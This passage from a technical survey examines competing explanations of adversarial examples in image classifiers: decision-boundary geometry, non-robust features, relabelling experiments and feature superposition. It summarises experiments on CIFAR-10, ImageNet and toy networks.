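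They then split images into low spatial frequencies, which describe broad shapes and shading, and high ones, which describe fine detail. In ordinary MNIST and ImageNet networks, the decision boundary was close to the images in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, this pattern largely reversed. Since only the data had changed, the architecture can't be the reason for the original pattern.

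Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment is a more direct challenge to the dimpled model. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the boundary was fairly close to the images at all frequencies. When they trained another network on images with the high frequencies removed, its boundary was far away in those directions. The filtered images did not vary in those directions, so the directions lay entirely off the surface. If training generally used such directions to make its dents shallower, the boundary should have stayed close there.

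The two accounts may not fully conflict. The proof for two-layer networks suggests that sensitivity off the surface depends on the starting weights and on any penalty on large weights, both of which can differ between networks. Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and link directions off the surface with non-robust features. But if those directions predict the class in ordinary images, then saying that the boundary is close and saying that the network uses a faint feature describe the same thing.

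Some adversarial examples do seem to involve no such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these adversarial bugs. To find them, the researchers trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and measured how much altering an image changed the four networks' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that the alteration exploits a quirk of the attacked network, while a value near 1 means that it changes the other networks' output about as much as a real change of class would.

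They also made altered images designed to fool one network but not the others, then applied the small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes that the network had seen in training. The network then classified about 86% of these images correctly, while 95% of the images from ordinary PGD kept the wrong label. The first group fits the boundary account well, since its images seem to sit in small pockets surrounded by their true class. The ordinary PGD images do not fit this pattern, at least at the limit of 16/255 used here, which is twice the usual one.

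### Four tests that could separate the accounts

Varying the attack strength would help test the triangle explanation. If it is right, the trace should fade as stronger attacks move images toward the target mean, then return in the opposite direction once the images pass it. If the trace instead comes from dog features that the attack didn't change, we would expect it to remain at the target mean and keep the same direction.

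The limit on the pixel change is a poor measure of strength for this purpose, because images move different distances under the same limit. It would be better to sort them by how far their features travelled:

$$t = \frac{(h_\text{altered}-h_\text{original})\cdot(\mu_\text{target}-\mu_\text{true})}{\|\mu_\text{target}-\mu_\text{true}\|^2}$$

Each range of $t$ would need its own label-only baseline, and the kind of adversarial example may also differ between ranges. Crawford and colleagues found that a sizeable share of the examples from weak attacks were bugs, whereas stronger attacks mostly changed features that the other networks also used. If the trace changes with attack strength, a change in mechanism could therefore be the cause. The boundary account also doesn't specify where a given attack will stop, so we can't use it to predict how strong the trace will be after, say, ten steps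 of PGD.

Choosing the target classes at random would help test this explanation. Paiton and colleagues found that the mix of wrong classes around an image depends on its true class, and that adversarial training usually makes this mix more even. Random targets prevent the mix from revealing the true class. The triangle still predicts a trace, because examples that started in A and C approach B from different sides however B was chosen. If the trace disappeared with random targets, it probably came from the wrong label.

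The feature account also predicts that a trace will survive random targets, so this test alone can't distinguish the two accounts. The boundary account doesn't clearly predict how much will survive, because a random target is often further away than the nearest wrong class, and reaching it may take a larger change that disturbs more of the original features.

**Decode only from directions that leave the logits unchanged.** Let the columns of $U$ be nine perpendicular unit vectors that span all the differences $w_j - w_k$. Subtracting the part of the features that lies along them gives:

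$$h_\perp = h - UU^{\top}h$$

The remaining component, $h_\perp$, has no effect on the differences between logits. (If the same amount can be added to every logit, there is also a tenth direction to remove.) Researchers could train a probe to predict the class from $h_\perp$ on clean images, then apply it to images altered toward random target classes. If the attack does little more than cross a boundary, $h_\perp$ should hardly change, and the probe should detect "dog" about as well in the altered image as in the original. If the probe outputs "cat" instead, the attack has changed cat-related features that it did not need to change to alter the classifier's output.

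A failure to decode anything would be less informative, because in a collapsed network the probe would fail on clean images too. The probe's score on clean images is therefore an essential comparison. The test also ignores any trace in the logits, which can contain a lot of information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's highest logits often predicted details of a scene other than the target, such as the number or colour of background objects, well above chance. Attackers edit pixels, so some movement in $h_\perp$ is unavoidable, and the boundary account doesn't specify how much would be too much.

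One way to test the boundary account is to train a new network on altered images, labeled with the attack's target classes rather than their true ones. If adversarial examples are only quirks of the original network, the new one should learn nothing useful from them. If the targets are drawn at random from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a dog photograph is equally likely to get any label, including "dog", so the new network should score about 10% on ordinary test images. If a fixed rule labels every dog "horse", the network should score even lower, because it can learn to answer "horse" when shown a dog. Ilyas and colleagues found that new networks did much better than this, which is a serious problem for the simple version of the boundary account.

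The dimpled model offers an explanation. Suppose the original boundary passes a distance $\epsilon$ below the dogs and $\epsilon$ above the cats, and the network labels everything above it "dog". The attack moves the dogs down by $2\epsilon$ and the cats up by $2\epsilon$, and each gets the other's label. Shamir and colleagues argue that a new network trained on these altered images will again place its boundary about $\epsilon$ from them. The new boundary therefore passes $\epsilon$ above the lowered dogs, which is still $\epsilon$ below the dogs' original position. An unaltered dog lies above that boundary, so the new network labels it "dog", although every dog in its training data was labelled "cat".

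This argument depends on the new boundary staying close to the altered images. If the boundary passed more than $2\epsilon$ above the lowered dogs, the new network would label ordinary dogs "cat". The geometry alone does not rule that out, particularly if the new network has a different design. Shamir and colleagues also do not explain why changes made for one network so often fool another. Success on this test would therefore be evidence against isolated quirks, but would not by itself distinguish the dimpled model from the feature account.

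## Training new models on relabelled adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain features of the attack's target classes by training new networks on altered images labelled with those classes. The answer depends partly on what counts as a feature.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with $y = 1$ for dogs and $y = -1$ for cats. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that over all images its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or how strongly a faint pattern appears in its fine detail. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

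$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

This means that the feature tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if it still points the right way on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but its worst-case average is below zero.

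Suppose two features both average 0.8 for dogs and −0.8 for cats, and an attacker can shift the first by at most 0.3 and the second by up to 2. The attacker can lower the first feature's average for dogs only to 0.5, so that feature is robust. The second can be lowered to −1.2, which indicates a cat. Without an attacker, the two features are equally useful, so ordinary training doesn't favor the robust one.

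Scaling features to a variance of 1 makes faint patterns easy to move. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x) = v \cdot x$, a change of length $\varepsilon$ to the image can move it by up to $\varepsilon\|v\|$. A pattern that varies little from picture to picture needs large weights to reach that variance, and those weights also magnify the attacker's change.

Nakkiran considers this definition empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all real images. In the tilted classifier from the previous section, for example, adding ten times a number that is zero in every real image produces a feature that is useful and easy to flip, even though real images contain no faint clue to the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but argue that their experiment rules them out, because a network trained on the altered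 images would learn nothing that helps with ordinary ones if the attack had changed only the useless part of a feature.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran targeted PGD for 100 steps, limiting the length of the change to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 pixel values, shifts each value by about 2.3 brightness levels. They labelled each altered image with its target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "truck". Then they trained a new network from scratch on only these relabelled images and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

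With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad animal classes, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0%.

Because the targets were random, what a person sees in the original pictures does not predict the labels. The images labelled "truck" include dogs, ships and frogs. They have only PGD's changes in common, so the new network must have learned from those changes. It must also have learned something that occurs in ordinary photographs of trucks, because it recognised them.

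However, the useful part of the change could be a small shift in a robust feature. Gabriel Goh raised this concern in the debate about the experiment, and Engstrom and colleagues explain it with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Before the attack, random labels make this feature useless, because half the images labelled "cat" are dogs. If the attack can move the feature by 0.1 towards the target label, the images labelled "cat" average 0.1 and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network can learn this small difference and use it to classify ordinary images of cats and dogs.

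An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this leak can be substantial. They made another set of altered images by attacking an adversarially trained network, which relies mostly on robust features. A new network trained on that set with random targets still scored 25.2%. This figure probably overstates the leak in the main experiment, where PGD could produce the target label by changing non-robust features instead. Ilyas and colleagues also report that Goh obtained only a little accuracy from leaked robust features. Still, non-robust features may not account for all of the 63.3%.

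### Setting the visible class against the faint one

Ilyas and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with a fixed rule, $y \to y+1$, which moves each class to the next one on CIFAR-10's list. For example, they altered every dog towards "frog" and labelled it "frog", and altered every deer towards "dog" and labelled it "dog".

A new network can learn to predict the label "frog" from either the visible dog features or the faint frog features in the altered images. Both rules fit the training images, but they give different answers for an ordinary photograph of a dog, which has both visible and faint dog features. A network that learned the visible features will call it a frog, while one that learned the faint features will call it a dog, because in training those features appeared in altered pictures of deer labelled "dog".

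The rule also removes the benefit of the leak. In Engstrom and colleagues' example, if all dogs are relabelled as cats and all cats as dogs, the robust feature has a value near −0.9 in images labelled "cat". A network that uses this feature will misclassify ordinary cats and dogs, so robust features can only lower its score on them.

The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. On nine-class ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4%. Ilyas and colleagues got the opposite result when they made the training images by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely make that network output the target, so the images contained few faint features of the new class. A network trained on them gave the true label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%.

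Nakkiran points out that someone could ruin a classifier by imperceptibly altering every training picture, without changing any labels. Shifting every label in the relabelled training set back by one class gives the altered images their correct labels again. A network trained on them should then predict the class one before the correct one 43.7% of the time, for example calling dogs "deer".

### Measuring both kinds of evidence

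Nakkiran's version of the experiment most directly measures how much a new network learns from each class's features in an altered image. He used ResNet-18s, the same fixed rule and the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The new network gave the true label to 23.7% of ordinary test images and the shifted label to 40.4%. The first score shows that it had learned faint features of the target class, and the second that it had also learned what the pictures originally showed.

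The right baseline for the true label is below 10%, because a network that often answers with the shifted label has fewer answers left for the other classes. If it gives the shifted label 40.4% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the nine remaining classes, each gets 6.6%. The last column of the table gives this baseline for every version of the experiment. It is a rough guide, since real mistakes are not evenly spread.

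| How the altered training images were made | True label | Shifted label | True label if the other answers were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues: PGD on an ordinary network | 43.7% | 16.2% | 9.3% |
| Ilyas and colleagues: PGD on an adversarially trained network | 5.8% | 65.5% | 3.8% |
| Nakkiran: PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
| Nakkiran: PGD, overall length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% |
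| Nakkiran: special attack, 8/255 per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% | 2.7% |
| Nakkiran: special attack, overall length 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% | 3.2% |

In all three rows for PGD on an ordinary network, the true label scores several times higher than an even spread across classes would give. But the balance between the two classes varies a lot. Faint target features clearly had more influence than true-class features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, but less in Nakkiran's with the per-pixel limit. The two groups used different networks, numbers of steps and kinds of limit, and neither tested which difference mattered. Nakkiran's limit on overall length was five times larger than Ilyas and colleagues', yet the target features had less influence, so a larger change to an image doesn't necessarily add more target features.

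This matters because the original authors used the balance in their own results to argue against Nakkiran. They replied that if PGD added only a little target evidence, a new network should mostly learn the visible class. In one of his two PGD experiments, the network did mostly learn the visible class, but the true label still scored far too high for the target evidence to be negligible.

The scores also depend on which features a new network learns most easily. If faint features are easier, the network may get its training labels right without learning much about the visible dog, and the score for the shifted label will then understate how much evidence of the dog the pictures contain. A score of 40.4% shows that the same altered pictures contain evidence for both classes that a network can learn. It doesn't show whether the attacked network's last-layer features keep a trace of the true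 class, because the new network starts from the pixels, in which anyone can see a dog.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

The last two rows of the table come from images that Nakkiran built to fool one network and no others. He trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting points. His attack on the network $f$ then made small steps that lower the combined loss

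$$L(f, x, y_\text{target}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards predicting "frog", while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting "dog". With the per-pixel limit, the attack fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network not used in the attack gave the target label to only 0.8% of the same images, compared with 52.1% of images made with ordinary PGD.

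A network trained on these images with the fixed rule gave the true label to 2.5% of ordinary test images, about what we would expect if it had learned nothing about the target class. It gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned the visible class. Crawford and colleagues repeated this with random targets, so that the visible class did not predict the label, and the new network's accuracy was 11.3%, barely above chance. The attacked network had classified almost every training image as its target class, but the images contained hardly any target features that another network could learn and use.

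The construction's second term rewards changes that make the other ten networks more confident of "dog", so it could add faint dog features that offset faint frog features, rather than only leaving frog features out. The result therefore shows that there is no useful target evidence on balance, which is slightly weaker than showing that there is none. It still shows that an attack can produce a wrong label without giving a new network anything useful to learn about the target class.

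Nakkiran also made an artificial dataset whose classes had no faint differences, and a network trained on it still became easy to fool. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. A ResNet-18 was also robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer for almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels apparently made its output change very steeply around the images, as the decision-boundary account would suggest.

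Ilyas et al. accepted all this and saw it as support for a narrower claim. They had trained five network designs on the altered images from their ResNet-50 and found that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most. Nakkiran's images fit the low end of this trend, because they fool no other network and a new network trained on them learns nothing. So whether an adversarial example fools other networks is a good clue to whether it contains features the networks share.

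### Whether the new network only copies the old one

In the relabelling experiment, the labels come from a trained network, so they also contain information about that network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that this information could fully explain the experiment's result. The new network may be learning to imitate the old one, a process called distillation.

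He demonstrated this with unaltered images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, after which it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, and labelled each with the network's incorrect prediction. A new network trained only on these incorrectly labelled images still classified 49.7% of test images correctly.

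In another experiment, he used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". He then trained a new network on only the clothes and these labels, and it classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

His smallest example is the hardest for the feature account to explain. He scattered 32 points over a square, gave each a random label and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. Random labels have no pattern, so the network's boundary was arbitrary. He then trained a new network on adversarial examples with their wrong labels, and it classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. The new network seems to have recovered part of an arbitrary boundary, which the dimpled model allows.

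The original authors replied that their result holds even when the old and new networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It could only be copying features, which is what they had claimed. For example, if the old network labels a horse on green grass "frog" because of the green, a network trained on that label will also learn to associate green with frogs, and many real frogs are green.

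This reply works well for Wallace's mislabelled photographs, which probably do resemble the classes they were mistaken for, but less well for the 32 points, which had no genuine pattern to pass on. Nakkiran's special images support the reply more strongly. Their labels agree with the old network's output just as well as those from ordinary PGD, so imitation should work equally well with both, but it fails with his images. Imitation alone therefore can't explain the 63.3%, and the images must also contain something that other networks respond to.

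Wallace is right that success doesn't require adversarial changes, and that the new network's accuracy depends on the old one's. The remaining dispute is whether these features belong to the photographs or to the networks that learn from them. One way to investigate this is to train networks differently and see whether they use the same features.

### Features that other training methods don't use

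Li, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023) compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled images. One trains a network to recognise differently cropped and coloured copies of the same picture, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They argued that these methods should also benefit from non-robust features if those features are as real as visible ones.

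They used a dataset that Ilyas and colleagues had built in a different way from the relabelled images. Ilyas and colleagues started with a random picture, say of a ship, and changed it until its last-layer features in an ordinary network matched those of a photograph of a dog. The result was labelled "dog" but still looked much more like the ship. When they used an adversarially trained network for the matching instead, the picture came to look like a dog, which gave a dataset of robust features. They found that ordinary training on either dataset gave good accuracy on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.7% with the first dataset and 85.4% with the robust one.

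Li and colleagues trained each network without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to its features and tested it on ordinary images. They divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on ordinary photographs, so a score of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset scored at least 0.79 with every method, while the non-robust dataset scored 0.43 with the cropping method and 0.31 at its lowest. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the noise-removal method scored 0.86 with robust features and 0.14 with non-robust ones. Ordinary training on labels scored 0.88 with robust features and 0.65 with non-robust ones.

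They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for one kind of training. But the comparison puts these features at a disadvantage, because the visible picture in the non-robust dataset has nothing to do with the label. Given a picture of a ship labelled "dog", a method that never sees the labels is likely to learn about the ship rather than the faint pattern that goes with "dog". In the robust dataset, the visible picture and the label agree. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the datasets were built, and a feature can be a real clue to the class even if a network needs labels to discover it.

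Their transfer experiment avoids this problem. Adversarial examples made on one label-trained network readily fooled two others with different designs, but examples made on a network trained by one method rarely fooled a network trained by another, even when both were ResNet-50s. So the training method affects which faint features a network responds to more than the design does. These results support the caution of Engstrom and colleagues, who had already said that they didn't attribute adversarial examples to the dataset alone.

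### How many adversarial examples use shared features

Nakkiran had shown that adversarial examples without useful features exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces them. Crawford and colleagues estimated this with the measure described in the previous section. Written out, it is

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_\text{original}),\, \tilde f(x_\text{altered})\big)}{\rho_{\,y,\,y_\text{wrong}}}$$

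Here $\tilde f$ is the average of the four other networks' class probabilities, and $\rho$ is the typical distance between real images of the two classes. $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

The table shows how many successful adversarial examples had a value below 0.10, meaning the change hardly affected the other networks. The attack was 100-step targeted PGD on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

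| Limit on the change | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network at the usual limit of 8/255, almost none of the adversarial examples were bugs specific to that network. At 1/255 most were, although the attack succeeded much less often, leaving 66.5% of images correctly classified. Experiments at the usual limit, including most of those on where altered images land, have probably studied examples that also affect other networks.

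The proportions depend on the cutoff. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum rather than two separate kinds. Smaller changes also tend to affect every network less, so some examples below the cutoff may contain a weak shared feature that was just enough to change the attacked network's prediction. The measure records how far the other networks' output moved, not whether it moved towards the target. A high value is therefore good evidence that the change matters to similar networks, but only indirect evidence that it contains features of the target class.

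The sharpness-aware column is better evidence that bugs and the features shared with other networks are separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It greatly reduced the share of bugs at small limits. But the smallest change that shifted the shared features had an average length of 0.38, the same as after ordinary training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. If the two were the same weakness, we would expect a method that suppresses bugs to make the shared features harder to exploit too.

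Crawford and colleagues also re-examined Ilyas and colleagues' dataset of robust features. An ordinarily trained network kept 42.2% accuracy on it at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness and concluded that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust. According to Crawford and colleagues, the network had learned non-robust features from the supposedly robust images. At 8/255, over 90% of the successful attacks on it strongly affected similar networks, and images built from its features looked like those built from an ordinary network's. A picture that visibly shows a dog can evidently still contain faint dog patterns, so the relabelling experiments can't completely separate the two kinds of feature.

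### Class information in the change alone

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, altered CIFAR-10 images with an untargeted one-step attack and subtracted the originals. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each original image's class from the difference alone. When the attacked network was a ResNet-18 whose weights had changed only slightly from their random starting values during training, the classifier fitted the differences almost perfectly and also worked well on those from test images. No linear classifier does nearly as well on the original images.

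They prove a version of this for a network with two classes, one hidden layer and random weights, $f(x) = a \cdot \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The gradient of its output with respect to the image is

$$\nabla f(x) = W^\top D_x\, a$$

The matrix $D_x$ removes the hidden units that are inactive for image $x$. If every unit were active, the gradient would be $W^\top a$ for every image. In a random network, about half are active, and the gradient is roughly 45 degrees from $W^\top a$. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of pixel values would be almost 90 degrees apart, so the gradients for all images point partly in the same direction, $W^\top a$. An untargeted attack moves dog images against the gradient and cat images along it, so a flat boundary separates all the changes made to dogs from all the changes made to cats.

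This random network contains no information about dogs or cats. The changes reveal the class because the attack's formula contains the true label, and the pattern they add to the picture is a meaningless direction in one network. Zhang and colleagues say that they explain why Ilyas and colleagues' experiment works. Their proof explains how a new network could learn labels from tiny changes, but not why the result works on clean photographs.

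The distinction may help explain why a new network trained on Nakkiran's special images learned the visible class only well enough to score 75.9%, though neither paper tests this explanation. If the changes contained a pattern that correlated with the labels but meant nothing in ordinary pictures, the network could have relied partly on that pattern during training and then done worse at test time, when it was absent.

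The pattern was weaker in fully trained networks. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 at a normal learning rate, a linear classifier could no longer separate the changes perfectly, though it still separated them better than the original images. A small two-layer network fitted the changes perfectly. Varying the number of PGD steps from 5 to 100 made little difference. A new network can probably learn such simple patterns easily, which would help explain how faint target features can compete with a clearly visible dog.

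The change could also be a source of the trace of the true class. A targeted attack lowers the loss $L = -\log p_t$ for the target $t$, and the direction in which this loss falls fastest is

$$-\nabla L = \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

At the start of an attack on a dog photograph, "dog" has nearly all the probability, so the gradient of the target class's log-probability is approximately $\nabla z_t - \nabla z_\text{dog}$, where $z_t$ and $z_\text{dog}$ are the target and dog logits. The first steps therefore raise the target logit and lower the dog logit. Even if the attacker picks the target at random, the change to the image also depends on the original class, and part of it is evidence against "dog". A probe on the last-layer features might use that evidence to recognise attacked dog photographs, along with any dog features the attack left intact.

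Zhang and colleagues' results don't show how strong this effect is. Their targeted test used the fixed rule $y \to y+1$, so the original class can be worked out from the target alone, and they don't report a label-only baseline for the untargeted attack. A test with random targets would settle the question. If a classifier that sees only the change beat the label-only baseline in that test, its score would show how much of the trace could come from the attack itself.

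## Experiments on features that share directions

The way a network stores its features may also make it easy to fool. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. An attacker can then raise the network's reading of one feature by changing unrelated ones.

### Six features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two activations but represents six features, each as a direction of length one. Its activations $h$ are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of that feature in the picture. The next layer reads feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction:

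$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's real strength. The sum is interference from the other features, which grows as their directions overlap more with $v_j$.

A photograph that contains only the dog feature gives $h = (0, 1)$, so the network computes 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The table shows two attacks that change only the other four features.

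| Feature | Direction | Change in the even attack | Change in the efficient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | −0.08 |
| Stripes | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Fence | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Shadow | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| **Final reading of cat** | | 1.12 | 0.80 |
| **Final reading of dog** | | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The even attack raises each of the four features by 0.4. Each increase alone adds at most 0.32 to the cat reading, but together they add 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 1.12. Their effects on the dog reading cancel out. The network therefore outputs "cat", although the attacker added no cat feature and the dog feature is as strong as before.

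Real layers can't be this crowded, because a dog alone produces a false reading of 0.8 for grass here, which would make the network useless. With hundreds of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Few features are active in a typical picture, so interference usually stays low, and the network can learn to ignore weak readings. But an attacker can push many features at once. If 400 features each overlap with cat by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the false reading of cat is 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. If those features otherwise point in unrelated directions, the reading of dog in a 512-dimensional layer changes by only about 0.04.

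Superposition can therefore switch on "cat" and leave the dog features active. But an attacker has no reason to spare them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that in a linear network, the most efficient attack of a given length changes each input feature in proportion to

$$v_i \cdot (w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog})$$

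The efficient attack in the table follows this rule and has the same length as the even one. It puts cat ahead by 0.6 instead of 0.12, partly by lowering the reading of dog to 0.2. An attack a quarter larger would land exactly on the cat direction and leave no reading of dog, as happened at $t = 1$ in the triangle example.

If the attacker could also change the cat and dog features, the rule would directly raise cat and lower dog. This would add some real evidence for cat, as the feature account predicts, but stripes and shadow would still change 1.4 times as much.

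### Toy models with more or less superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects robustness, using small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition indirectly by changing how often each feature appeared in the data, from always to 10% of the time across 30 models. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so training packs more of them into the same dimensions.

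The main attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, 10% as long as the average input. Gorton and Lewis measured how much this attack degraded the reconstructed features, compared with a model without superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and the correlation was about 0.99 for a second attack designed to disturb one feature at a time.

The one exception was that vulnerability to the main attack dipped when the features sat in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this, but a likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to exploit.

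Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so these models weren't tested on the same data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with rare features look more robust, not less. Their second experiment is a useful check because it changes superposition without changing how often features appear. They trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, these models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable.

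The new models also resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter too. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

### Predicting the attack from the directions

Stevinson and colleagues built small classifiers, unlike Gorton and Lewis, whose toy models have no classes. Each input contains one or more numbers as evidence for each class, and the true class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. The researchers could therefore compute the true class of any altered input and discard attacks that had changed the true class. The network compresses the input into $m$ hidden dimensions before it computes the $k$ logits.

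They compared PGD's changes with the rule for the most efficient attack. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 would be a perfect match and random directions scored about 0. The close match is not very surprising, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two logits is exactly the direction the rule gives, whether or not there is superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that the attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

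Changing the amount of superposition gives stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The table shows the share of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack as superposition increased.

| Size of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
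| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are presumably below 100% because they include ordinary mistakes and inputs whose true class changed. The number of classes alone can't explain the decline, since ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% while six classes in two dimensions gave only 31.0%. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues made one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then didn't change that class's inputs.

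The arrangement of directions also affected how often an attack on one network transferred to another. When the features appeared independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When the features formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the data constrained every network to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

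### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary image collections, with a narrow layer of $m$ numbers just before the logits. If an attack from dog to cat moves the features along $w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog}$, it should also change the logit of every other class $\ell$ in proportion to

$$w_\ell \cdot (w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog})$$

The final layer's weights are enough to calculate this prediction. The researchers compared it with how strongly each pixel change actually pushed towards classes other than the true and target classes, whose direction of change is obvious. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

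The transformers with two dimensions classified only 59% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but poor accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. ResNet-50s with the same narrow layers kept their accuracy above 94%, and their correlation also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33. The pattern also appeared without a narrow layer, when a stronger penalty on large weights made the transformer use fewer dimensions.

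Part of the correlation follows from how the final layer works. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so any movement along $w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog}$ must change the other logits in the predicted way. In two dimensions, an attack that raises the cat logit relative to the dog logit can't deviate far from that direction, but in ten dimensions it has many more ways to do so.

The wider layers hardly made the transformers more robust, which is a bigger problem for the theory. With a limit of 2/255, the transformers classified 11.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that narrow layers don't cause vulnerability simply by making a network less capable. But it also means that superposition in that layer had little effect on how often attacks succeeded. The cause could still be overlaps in earlier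 layers, or something else.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most in networks that are short of dimensions, and other weaknesses to matter more in other networks.

For networks with neural collapse, the formula predicts no side effects. Every other class's direction makes the same angle with the cat direction as with the dog direction, so $w_\ell \cdot (w_\text{cat} - w_\text{dog})$ is zero. This is why the score for the remaining class stayed at −0.5 throughout the triangle example.

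### Superposition in trained image networks

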